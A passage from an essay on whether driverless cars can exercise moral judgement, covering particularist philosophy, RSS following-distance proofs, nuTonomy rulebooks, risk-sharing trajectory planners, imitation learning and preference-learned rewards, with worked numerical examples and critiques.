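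McDowell also denies that a good person always decides by weighing reasons. When courage requires someone to stay, he says, the danger is silenced, which means that for the moment it is no reason to leave at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. A simple cost function still adds together lost time and the risk of injury, even when someone is lying in the road. An engineer can imitate silencing with a hard limit that no saving of time can override. She then has to specify when the limit applies, and McDowell would expect any formula for that to fail in some situations.

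Jonathan Dancy, who defends moral particularism, argued in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and later work that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from the library. In traffic, the impatience of the driver behind is normally a small reason to get moving, but not if that driver is trying to run down the person on the crossing. A programmer could add that exception, but on Dancy's view it could have its own exceptions, with no guarantee that they end.

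Many philosophers accept that exceptionless codes fail but keep principles anyway. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, discusses what this failure means for theories like that of W. D. Ross, whose duties are general but can give way to one another. Ross did not rank the duties in advance. He thought a person had to study each situation until she formed a considered opinion about which duty mattered most there. Keeping the principles therefore doesn't remove the need for judgement. An engineer could give each duty a term in a planner's cost function, but someone would still have to choose the weights, and fixed weights are chosen before the situation arises.

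### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) apply these ideas to weapons that choose their own targets, and they raise two objections.

The first argument, which builds on McDowell, is that moral decisions in war require moral judgement, which no list of rules can capture, and a computer can only follow rules. An autonomous weapon will therefore sometimes do wrong even when it has the facts right. The argument doesn't depend on particularism, because defenders of general moral theories, including John Stuart Mill, have also said that people need judgement to apply them. Purves and colleagues distinguish moral mistakes of this kind from empirical ones, such as taking a civilian for a soldier, and from practical ones. In those terms, the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman made an empirical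 mistake.

Purves and colleagues' second objection would apply even to a machine that never did anything wrong. They imagine a racist soldier who enlists because he wants to kill members of a particular group, but who obeys every order and kills only legitimate targets. He behaves as a good soldier would, yet most people would think something was wrong with his conduct, and with an army that deployed such men as a matter of policy, because he does not act for the right reason. On one account, acting for a reason requires something like a belief that a consideration counts in favour of the act. On another, the consideration must strike the person as important. Purves and colleagues think a machine can do neither. They conclude that there is always a moral reason against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions in war, though it could be outweighed if the machine behaved much better than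 human soldiers.

They hope their objections don't condemn driverless cars, which would have the advantage of making fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do. Driverless cars do seem different from weapons. A weapon is meant to select people to kill, while a car should almost always avoid touching anyone, and a pedestrian has a much stronger interest in whether the car stops than in why. The second objection would matter more if a car ever had to choose whom to hit. It doesn't support the prediction that cars will drive badly in new situations, because it is compatible with a machine that drives perfectly.

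### Order that people improvise

A more practical version of the view, which doesn't rely on any theory of virtue, is that much of what happens on the road is cooperation people work out on the spot, and a driverless car has to take part in it. Brown lists five elements that road users combine to make offers, accept them and show urgency: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. In *The Moment That The Driver Takes Over*, Song and Shangguan found that drivers supervising self-driving software similarly read its movements from moment to moment as signs of what it might do next, and took over when they expected trouble.

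Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023), in *Stopping Aside*, show how fine-grained this cooperation can be. They studied eight hours of video from a self-driving shuttle in Sion, a small Swiss town. The shuttle followed a fixed route at no more than 20 km/h and stopped whenever it met an unexpected obstacle. One street on the route was 2.40 metres wide, which left the 2.11-metre-wide shuttle about 15 centimetres on each side. In one clip, two pedestrians deal with the shuttle there without having been given a rule for the situation. A man about to enter the street sees the shuttle coming and waits behind the corner. A woman walking out of the street looks at him, apparently puzzled that he is standing still, then glances over her shoulder and sees the shuttle behind her.

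The lead author found 35 cases of pedestrians stopping aside like this, and in many of them the human operator on board thanked the pedestrians with a wave or a smile. The shuttle could follow its route without the operator, but it needed help from both the operator and pedestrians to fit smoothly into the traffic. Stockholm University quotes Hannah Pelikan, who has also filmed shuttle buses, as saying that human interaction has no "time-out mode". People read meaning into a person's hesitation, and they do the same when a car stops because its software can't determine what to do.

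Mlynář and colleagues also suggest that their descriptions could serve as a basis for building the practice into shuttles. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* reports on piggybacking, in which a driver at a junction goes out of turn by moving off with a car whose turn it is. This breaks a driving rule but keeps traffic moving. It was also relatively easy to implement, because the car already tracked who had arrived first and whether the way was clear. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), from Mcity, a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, notes that automated cars often passed up gaps that typical drivers would have taken, or started to turn and then braked hard. It lists better gap acceptance among the traits that developers should aim for.

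People improvised these practices before anyone described them, which suggests that descriptions will always lag behind practice. How much this matters depends on whether a car can learn a practice that no one has described.

### Learning without rules

The argument from rules has lost much of its force since Dreyfus began making it. Polanyi's example of knowledge that people can't put into words was recognising a face, and phones now do that to unlock themselves. Engineers trained networks on large numbers of faces instead of writing rules, and the networks learned the skill in a form that the engineers can't fully state either. So a machine can sometimes learn a skill that nobody can write as rules, and the companies that train cars on recorded driving are betting that judgement is another such skill.

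A trained network is still a computer program, and in that sense a set of rules. But McDowell was writing about principles that a person could formulate and then apply by deduction, and a billion numbers in a network are not principles of that kind. If his argument ruled out every physical mechanism, it would also rule out the brain. The first objection of Purves and colleagues needs the stronger premise that no computer can do what no one can codify. That premise was easier to accept when people thought of a program as a list of instructions.

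Dreyfus gave a better reply in the 1992 edition of his book, where he pointed out that neural networks face a problem of their own. A network that learns from examples has to extend them to new cases, and it may do so using a similarity that no human would consider relevant. To generalise as people do, it might need something like a human body and human needs. This is close to Brown's point about the most similar situation, and it applies to systems that learn as well as to those that follow rules. A network that has learned from a million drivers how people treat pedestrians and slow vehicles can still respond wrongly to the piano.

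### How far to trust human intuition

The argument so far depends on the assumption that people do well in new situations. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a paper on when intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for studying the errors intuition causes, and Klein for studying how firefighters use it well. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and when people have had enough practice with good feedback to learn those cues. Feeling confident is not enough, because people often feel sure of intuitions that meet neither condition.

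Everyday driving is fairly well suited to learning from experience, because the road is mostly regular and a driver who brakes too late finds out at once. Emergencies are not, because most drivers never hit a pedestrian and so can't have learned what to do in the two seconds afterwards. A fleet operator has an advantage because it can collect data on near misses from thousands of cars and train all of them on it. But the fleet has no more practice than a driver at handling something that has happened only once.

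Klein's findings about firefighters also complicate Brown's claim that people don't just repeat the most similar case. The firefighters usually started from a familiar pattern, but before acting they imagined how the obvious response would work in that particular building, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. An engineer could try to build this check into a car, and simulating the piano's next few seconds with reasonable physics would show that the piano wasn't slowing down.

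Still, Kahneman and Klein's conditions count against people less than they might seem to, because a driver brings more than driving experience to a strange scene. She has spent her whole life among people who crouch, point and look worried, and has had constant feedback on what they meant. The woman who crouched in front of a Waymo to coax out a cat was an unusual sight on the road, but anyone who has seen a person looking for something under a sofa could have guessed what she was doing. This suggests that human intuition is most reliable in new situations made of familiar parts.

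Judgement also needs time. At 30 mph a car travels 6.7 metres in half a second, and a driver surprised by a hazard will hardly have reached the brake by then, since Exponent estimated that a reaction at night takes two to three seconds. A driver who swerves within half a second is acting on reflex or habit, and it would be odd to praise or blame her for her judgement. McDowell could answer that moral perception can be very fast because it involves no deliberation, but the driver still has to see what is in front of her before she can recognise what the situation requires.

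Drivers make most of their judgements earlier, when they choose a speed or decide to hang back from someone who looks unsteady, and later, when they decide whether it is safe to move again. The strongest cases for the view involve these slower judgements. The police officer waving traffic through a red light, the family at the kerb and the woman beside the Waymo all left several seconds or more to work out what was happening. A car has those seconds too, and its designers can use them for slower software or a call to a human.

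### What would count against the view

The prediction that cars will keep failing where a careful person would cope can be tested. A company could freeze its software, and outsiders could then invent situations made of parts that people know from ordinary life but unlike anything in the training data. Careful human drivers would face the same situations. If the car did as well as the drivers, and did so again on a new set, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. One success would mean little, because the situation might have resembled something in the training data after all. The second set would need to be new because the company could have trained the car on the first.

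Driving records could also count against this view, though less clearly. If a fleet entered a series of new cities and had fewer first-time failures in each, without its engineers writing a separate fix for every kind of failure, it would be learning something more general than a list of fixes. Brown's position would gain support if the number of new failures stayed the same from city to city.

None of this would answer the second objection of Purves and colleagues, which applies even if the machine behaves perfectly. A reply would have to show that a machine can treat a consideration as a reason, or that acting for a reason requires less than they suppose. A record of safe driving, however long, would not settle either question.

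## The view that moral judgement can be written as rules and costs

Every driverless car already trades one person's risk against another person's time, whether or not philosophers think that judgement can be written as rules. Some engineers conclude that they should deliberately write the trade-off down, so that others can read it and object.

### A following distance that comes with a proof

In tort law, the duty of care requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. Courts decide what counts as "reasonable" case by case, which doesn't give programmers a rule they can code. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the duty. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua all worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance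 technology.

RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from driving into it. The model starts from five rules that most drivers would accept: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

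The first rule turns into a formula for the gap that a car must keep from the one in front. The formula assumes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, speeds up during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the front car did. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The values below are illustrative.

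| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | smallest safe gap between the two cars | to be calculated |
| v_r | speed of the rear car | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |
| v_f | speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | hardest acceleration of the rear car while it responds | 2 m/s² |
| b_r | weakest braking that the rear car will then apply | 5 m/s² |
| b_f | hardest braking to expect from the front car | 8 m/s² |

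The rear car covers 7.75 metres before it starts braking and 25.6 metres while braking. The front car needs 14.1 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 7.75 + 25.6 − 14.1, or about 19.3 metres. With a response time of two seconds, closer to that of a surprised human driver, the gap would have to be 56 metres.

If the gap falls below this distance, the situation counts as dangerous, and after the response time the rear car must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. A stationary car in a dangerous situation must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the one in front. They take each dangerous situation in turn and show that it ends in a safe gap or a full stop before the cars can touch. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that the rule prevents collisions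 between cars driving one behind another.

The proof holds only if the front car never brakes harder than b_f. An engineer could remove that assumption by making b_f infinite, which means treating every car ahead as if it could stop instantly. The gap in the example would then grow to about 33 metres, and traffic would hardly flow. Choosing 8 m/s² therefore means deciding how much danger to accept to keep traffic moving, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should make that choice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the moral content explicit by restating RSS in the logic of duties, as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

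### Rules in order of priority

RSS mostly concerns keeping clear of other road users, and gives little guidance for a car that can do so only by breaking some other rule. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used for such cases at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

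A rule in a rulebook is a score for how badly a course of events violates some requirement, with zero for full compliance. The score for speeding might be the number of seconds above the limit, so a car with good reason to speed would still do so as briefly as possible. The score for hurting people might be the kinetic energy the car transfers to human bodies. The rulebook also ranks the rules. One course of events is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher-ranked rule.

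Suppose a person steps out in front of the car, too close for it to stop, on a road with a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic. If the car brakes in its lane, it hits her and transfers about 1,000 joules to her body. If it swerves, it hits nobody but travels 15 metres on the wrong side of the line. The rule against harming people ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car swerves. It would do the same to spare her only 10 joules, or if it had to stay across the line for 100 metres, because no amount of lower-ranked violation can outweigh a difference in harm to people. Censi and colleagues give almost the same example, with an obstacle in place of the person.

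*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a weighted cost function is a special case of a rulebook in which every rule has equal rank. Rulebooks also allow two rules to have no ranking relative to each other, for example when one protects property and the other protects animals. The engineer can leave the ranking open until someone with the authority to decide it does so.

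Ranking rules works well when the outcome of each path is certain. It is harder when only the probabilities are known, because every path carries some small chance of hurting someone. A car that applied the top rule strictly would always choose the path with the lowest chance, even if the difference were one in a billion and the safer path took an hour longer, and it might never set off at all. Somebody has to decide which differences in risk are too small to matter, and that requires the sort of number that ranking seemed to make unnecessary. Much of the recent work on rulebooks concerns this problem, including *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), which also stresses that a "rule" can stand for comfort or a user's preference as well as for a law.

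The ranking can also contain a moral choice that many people would reject. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave a planner simulated input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was doing 9.5 m/s, and the researchers capped its braking at 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, which made the impact faster but not the car's fault.

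A company's lawyers might like that ranking, and it also has a moral case, since the driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong. But someone who cared mainly about injuries would reverse it. The disagreement is easy to see because the two rulebooks differ in a single line.

### Risk as something to share out

A car affects people's safety long before any collision. A car that moves half a metre to the left as it passes a cyclist lowers the risk to her and raises the risk to its own passenger and any oncoming driver. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) present a planner that tries to divide this risk fairly in ordinary traffic. They treat the trolley-style choice between victims as an extreme case of the same problem.

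For each candidate path, the planner calculates a risk for every road user, where

risk = probability of a collision × severity of the harm.

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm is a number from 0 to 1, which the researchers fitted to American crash records so that it tracks the chance of a serious injury. It depends largely on how much the collision changes a person's speed. That change is the closing speed multiplied by the other party's share of the combined mass. If a 2,000 kg car hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.6 m/s and the car's by about 0.4 m/s. The formula also accounts for the angle, the point of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The researchers deliberately left out age and gender.

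For each path, the planner calculates the highest risk that each person faces at any moment. It sets aside any path on which that risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level, unless no better path is available. It scores the remaining paths on risk, comfort and progress. The risk score has four terms.

- Total risk is the average of everyone's risk.
- Equality is the average difference in risk between each pair of people.
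- The worst-off term is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of how likely it is.
- Responsibility is a discount on the risk of people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule, and the planner subtracts it from total risk.

The discount can never reach 100%, so a jaywalker is always given some weight. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small discount, however well they drive, because of the mass and speed they bring into traffic.

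An invented example, with risks in thousandths, shows why one term isn't enough.

| Path | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Cyclist | Average | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Move further over | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

A planner that minimized only total risk would pass close to the cyclist, since the average risk is slightly lower that way. With equal weight on the equality term, passing close scores 7 and moving over scores 4, so the car moves over.

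The researchers ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. All four principles were meant to have equal weight, but the team left out responsibility because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car. They also ran a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They looked mainly at the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. The ethical planner put everyone outside the car, particularly pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk than the selfish one did, while the car's own risk was similar.

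This is encouraging, but the test measured the quantity the planner was built to minimise. The harm from crashes that occurred in the simulations is a more independent measure, and for all the people outside the car taken together, it was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the difference between the results on the two measures to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

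### Later planners

Two later projects build on this planner. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used its terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off person to train a car by trial and error, in a simulator that replays traffic recorded by Waymo. The car earns rewards for good driving and must keep its accumulated ethical cost below a limit. Because dangerous moments are rare in the recordings, the car has to train on them disproportionately often. They report that their system lowered ethical risk compared with other methods and still drove well.

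*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) criticises the earlier planner for estimating risk only from the car's own point of view. Suppose the car overtakes through a slower driver's blind spot and cuts in. The earlier planner estimates little risk because the car's next move is already planned, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there. The new planner therefore also estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's next move. In 683 simulated scenarios, a car that balanced everyone's risk took on 7.5 to 8.7% more risk than a self-interested one, and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%.

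The researchers also tried a purely altruistic car, which ignored its own risk. It did worst on overall risk, because it took on a lot of danger without helping the others much more than the balanced car did. That would have been hard to predict without a simulation, which is a good reason to simulate a principle before adopting it. Still, most of the scenarios were T-junctions, the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the other traffic again didn't react to the car. If much of driving is cooperation that people work out on the spot, a test in which other drivers don't respond omits a large part of it.

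### Stay or pull over

The same arithmetic applies after a collision, when a car has to choose between staying where it is and pulling over to clear the lane. Let p be the probability that somebody is underneath the car or caught on it, and q the probability that another vehicle will run into the scene if the car stays. Purely for illustration, let the harm of dragging a person be 0.9, the harm of being struck while stationary 0.5, p 0.1 and q 0.02. Then

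risk of moving = p × harm of dragging = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

risk of staying = q × harm of being struck = 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

and the car stays. The two risks are equal when p is about 0.011, so with these weights the car should move only if it is almost 99% sure that nobody is there. That seems a decent piece of moral reasoning, and more careful than many drivers would manage.

A car that misread where the impact was, as the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco did, would set p to zero. The risk of moving would then be zero and the risk of staying would still be 0.01, so the car would move, even though its ethical weights were unchanged. Any estimate of p below 0.011 would have the same result.

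The other methods fail in the same way. RSS forbids a stationary car to set off when the situation is dangerous, but it defines danger as a short distance to something in the scene model. A rulebook that scores the energy transferred to human bodies gives zero, the best possible score, to a path with no known people on it. The worst-off term ignores probability, so a tiny p shouldn't matter, but it still omits anyone missing from the scene model because the planner calculates harm only for people it has detected. Li and Okhrin acknowledge that they assume a reliable perception module.

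Real cars don't always classify what they detect consistently. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*, federal investigators found that the software had classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle. A harm formula that treats people inside vehicles differently from people outside them would have produced a different result each time the label changed.

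An engineer could set a minimum value for p. After any impact, the software might treat the chance that somebody is under the car as at least 0.02 until a sensor or a human has confirmed otherwise. The risk of moving would then be at least 0.018, and the car in the example would stay. This is a good rule, but it overrides the scene model's estimate and leaves the ethics unchanged. Someone also has to specify when the minimum applies, because a car that always assumed a 2% chance of a person underneath would never drive.

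### What speaks for writing it down

The best argument for explicit rules is that outsiders can find mistakes in them. Geisslinger and colleagues' preprint contains one. The planner subtracts a responsibility term from a total-risk term, but as printed, the responsibility term is a sum and the total-risk term is an average. Suppose there are ten road users, and one of them, a jaywalker, has a discount of one half. The average adds a tenth of his risk to the score and the discount subtracts half of it, so on these two terms a path that endangers him more gets a better score. The surrounding text makes clear that the researchers intended the opposite, so this is presumably a notation error. A reader can find it in ten minutes by checking the formulas, whereas if a network had learned to value jaywalkers negatively, people might find out only from the way the car drove.

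Proving that a rule is safe also takes much less effort than demonstrating safety by driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put human driving at about one death per million hours, and suggest that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the driving would have to be repeated whenever somebody changed the planning code. Waymo's driverless mileage up to August 2026 is less than 1% of that distance. A proof about a following distance still holds when a company enters a new city, but it covers only the rule, and sensors still need testing.

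People can debate written rules before anyone gets hurt. Speed limits, for example, accept some risk for the sake of mobility, and voters can object to them. The people who write a rule for a car have months to think about it and can consult cyclists and trauma surgeons, whereas a driver in an emergency has a second or two to decide, and her mood may affect what she does. The rule also treats everyone alike. A human driver may leave more room for a cyclist who looks respectable, but a formula with no variable for appearance can't directly take it into account.

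When every car follows the same rules, a bad rule affects all of them, as in the Cruise recall, where every car had the same fault. That fault was also quick to correct, however, whereas the habits of human drivers can't be corrected through a recall.

### Who sets the weights

Most engineers who devise these methods don't want to choose the important numbers themselves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave them to regulators. Censi and colleagues say the main priorities should come from national or global rules, after an informed public debate. Geisslinger and colleagues call for a social consensus, and suggest that countries or even individual users might want different settings.

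Letting users choose seems the weakest of these ideas. The same researchers note that passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others, so users would probably keep an adjustable car on a selfish setting most of the time. People outside the car would have no say in that setting, though they bear much of the risk.

Governments have known about the question for a decade. Streetsblog USA's *Will U.S. DOT's Self-Driving Car Rules Make Streets Safer for Walking* (2016) quotes federal guidance asking companies to be transparent in developing their methods for resolving conflicts between safety, mobility and legality, and to include input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. In July 2026, Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) reported that American officials at every level were still debating where driverless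 cars may operate and who should write the rules. A public debate about the weight of the equality term seems some way off, and until there is one, companies will set the weights by default.

Equal weights are not neutral. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, scored four ways for a car to handle a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where solid lines forbid overtaking. In their model, a policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't like being followed for long. When each had a third of the weight, overtaking with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind scored worst.

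Many cyclists would be surprised to hear that this outcome gave their interests equal weight. The outcome probably arose because each score is an average over the whole manoeuvre, so a brief close pass lowers the cyclist's score only slightly, while a car behind her lowers it for as long as it stays there. This way of scoring reflects someone's decision about how fear works. Suryana and colleagues also found that the ranking changed considerably with the weights, but the shape of the formula may have mattered more here, and it will get less public attention because it sounds like a technical detail.

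Li and Okhrin also publish their numbers, which allows the same kind of scrutiny. Their training reward gives 25 points for reaching the destination and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. A separate ethical cost is added to these deductions, so the system doesn't treat hitting a pedestrian and leaving the road as equivalent, but a citizens' panel might still question why both carry the same deduction.

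### When the rules conflict

Engineers can prevent some conflicts between rules by choosing them carefully. RSS sets a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby vehicle, and on a simple road the car can satisfy all of them by obeying the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this could easily fail if the car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, because it could then be required to accelerate and brake at once. They left that duty out of the model, so the rules stay consistent partly because they require less of the car.

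A rulebook settles conflicts between rules by ranking them, but the right ranking can depend on the circumstances. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driverless cars, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and lets the order of the groups change. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above road compliance, so that it can drive against the traffic. This is sensible, but the car then needs another rule to identify which circumstances it is in. McDowell would say that recognising the circumstances already requires judgement.

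When a planner adds up its principles instead of ranking them, conflicts between them can go unnoticed. On one path, a passenger might have a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 4, in thousandths. The average is 2.5 and the difference is 3, so Geisslinger and colleagues' first two terms, weighted equally, add up to 5.5. On another path, both people have a risk of 4, so the average is 4, the difference is zero and the total is 4. The planner chooses the second path because its total is lower, even though that path quadruples the passenger's risk and doesn't reduce the cyclist's.

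Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The worst-off term wouldn't prevent it if the possible injuries were the same on both paths. The costs for comfort and delay might prevent it, and a car may seldom have to choose between two such paths. A smaller weight on equality would also help, and with only two people, any weight below half that of total risk is enough. Tolksdorf and colleagues mention a published critique that argues more generally that some of the planner's principles can directly oppose each other. The example suggests that the critics have a point, though it also shows how quickly someone can identify a conflict once the formula is written down.

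### Harms that have no variable

A formula can account only for factors it has a term for. The harm model in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner covers collisions and uses mass, speed, angle and point of impact. It has no variable for being trapped. If a car using this model detected with certainty that a woman was lying underneath it, the nearest thing it could calculate would be the harm of being bumped. The Cruise robotaxi's top speed during the dragging was roughly a jogger's pace, so the model would badly underestimate the danger, even with p set to one. Whoever chose the 0.9 in the stay-or-move calculation already knew that dragging was possible.

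Engineers can now add a term for dragging, as they can for other harms that somebody has thought of. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in the software on nuTonomy's cars, and estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, down to "do not scare farm animals". That is a manageable number, and the farm-animal rule suggests that the team had thought hard about rare situations, but they could count only the situations they were able to imagine. A list of 200 could easily lack a rule about people who crouch and look under the car, as the woman did before the cat's death in San Francisco.

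Censi and colleagues' rulebooks allow engineers to learn some of the violation scores, and even some of the priorities, from recorded driving, while the handwritten safety rules stay at the top. A learned score might account for the crouching woman even if no one had defined a category for her, provided that enough of the recorded drivers had met someone like her and waited.

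## The view that judgement can be learned from people

Engineers can record drivers waiting even if they can't list every reason a driver might wait. Supporters of learning see this as the way to avoid the problem with written rules. Researchers use recordings of human driving, people's choices between possible actions, and the large body of text in which people have explained the world. These sources differ in how they can help a car handle a situation that nobody prepared for.

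### Copying what drivers did

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van using camera images. He later trained it on the steering of a human driver, a method that engineers call imitation learning. In a common modern version, the training software calculates a loss for each recorded moment:

loss = −log π(a | o)

Here o is what the sensors recorded, a is what the driver did next, and π(a | o) is the probability the network gave that action. Suppose a driver braked when a ball rolled into the street. If the network gave braking a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If adjusting the network raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Training lowers the average loss over millions of such moments.

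A network that learns from recordings of human drivers doesn't need anyone to explain why a driver braked, so it can pick up habits that no one has described, perhaps including the pause a driver makes to let someone else go first. But the recordings leave out the driver's reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chipmaker NVIDIA on a driving model of the same name, calls imitation only a proxy for the real aim, which is to pursue what the expert was trying to achieve. A driver who slows down near a school may have seen a child between two parked cars, or may be looking for a house number. A network that learns to slow down near school signs will match both recordings, but may then fail to slow down for a child on a street without a sign.

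Small errors also compound. The recordings show situations that human drivers' decisions led to, but when the network drives, its own decisions determine what it sees next. If it drifts slightly towards the kerb, it sees the road from a position that is rare in the recordings, and it becomes more likely to make another mistake. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of error. If the errors were independent, it would make an average of 0.06 errors in a one-minute drive. If the first error instead made every later decision wrong, the average would be about 18. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that in the worst case the total number of errors grows with the square of the driving time.

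Engineers have partial remedies. Pomerleau altered his images to show the road from off-centre, and paired them with the steering that would bring the van back. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) reports that plain imitation could not handle complex driving even with 30 million recorded examples, so Waymo's researchers added artificial mistakes and penalties for collisions. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* describes AlpaGym, a training simulator in which each of the car's decisions changes what happens next. All of these methods teach a car to recover from mistakes that someone thought to include or a simulator happened to produce, but an unfamiliar situation may differ from anything in the car's recordings before the car has made any mistake.

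Recordings of human driving contain few rare events. An open dataset from NVIDIA holds 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries. At an average of 30 mph, that would be about 52,000 miles, so an event that happens once in a million miles would have about a 5% chance of appearing. Robotaxi companies have far more data, but they can't have recorded many human drivers in the seconds after hitting a pedestrian. They would also have to sort those recordings, because some would show drivers fleeing. NVIDIA's annotators sensibly discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving, but this means that people have already judged which conduct is worth copying.

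### Turning comparisons into a reward

People can often judge driving that they could never safely demonstrate. Nobody can ask volunteers to run someone over and record what they do next, but a researcher can show them two simulated responses and ask which is better. The usual way to learn from such answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score R and assumes that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

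If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network that produces the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to take the higher-scoring ones more often.

The scoring network scores any situation, including those that nobody compared, so it can apply people's preferences to new cases. But its scores may be meaningless in those cases. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches for high scores and will find actions that score well only because the network is wrong.

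In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied the method to crashes that braking can't prevent. They wrote 200 scenarios and reduced each to 40 numbers describing details such as the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each direction. The software could keep the car on course or steer it left or right. The team used 160 scenarios for training and the other 40 for testing.

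The researchers graded the software against two moral theories. The utilitarian answer was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, which meant swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course. Few Kantians would accept that as a summary of Kant, and software could get every answer right while ignoring the scenario, so they used this condition only to check that their training process worked.

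Two raters from a college population, neither trained in ethical theory, compared pairs of responses. The default reward weighted the preferences learned from their choices at 0.7 and a handwritten safety score at 0.3. Software trained on this reward gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the team removed the human feedback and trained the software directly on a reward they had designed, the figure rose to 90.3%.

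Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded apparent heroism over outcomes, favouring self-sacrifice or inaction over steering harm towards fewer people, and that the software faithfully learned this preference. They connect the preference to omission bias, the well-documented tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act.

The software never chose to swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios, although that was the utilitarian answer in half of them. A taste for heroism doesn't obviously explain why it would avoid the left. A caption in the paper gives overfitting as the cause, meaning that the scoring network learned accidental features of a small set of ratings. With only two raters, that seems at least as likely. The 90.3% is the peak of a training curve, so it isn't directly comparable with the 42.5% from the test set. The researchers say that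 their finding applies only to these two raters.

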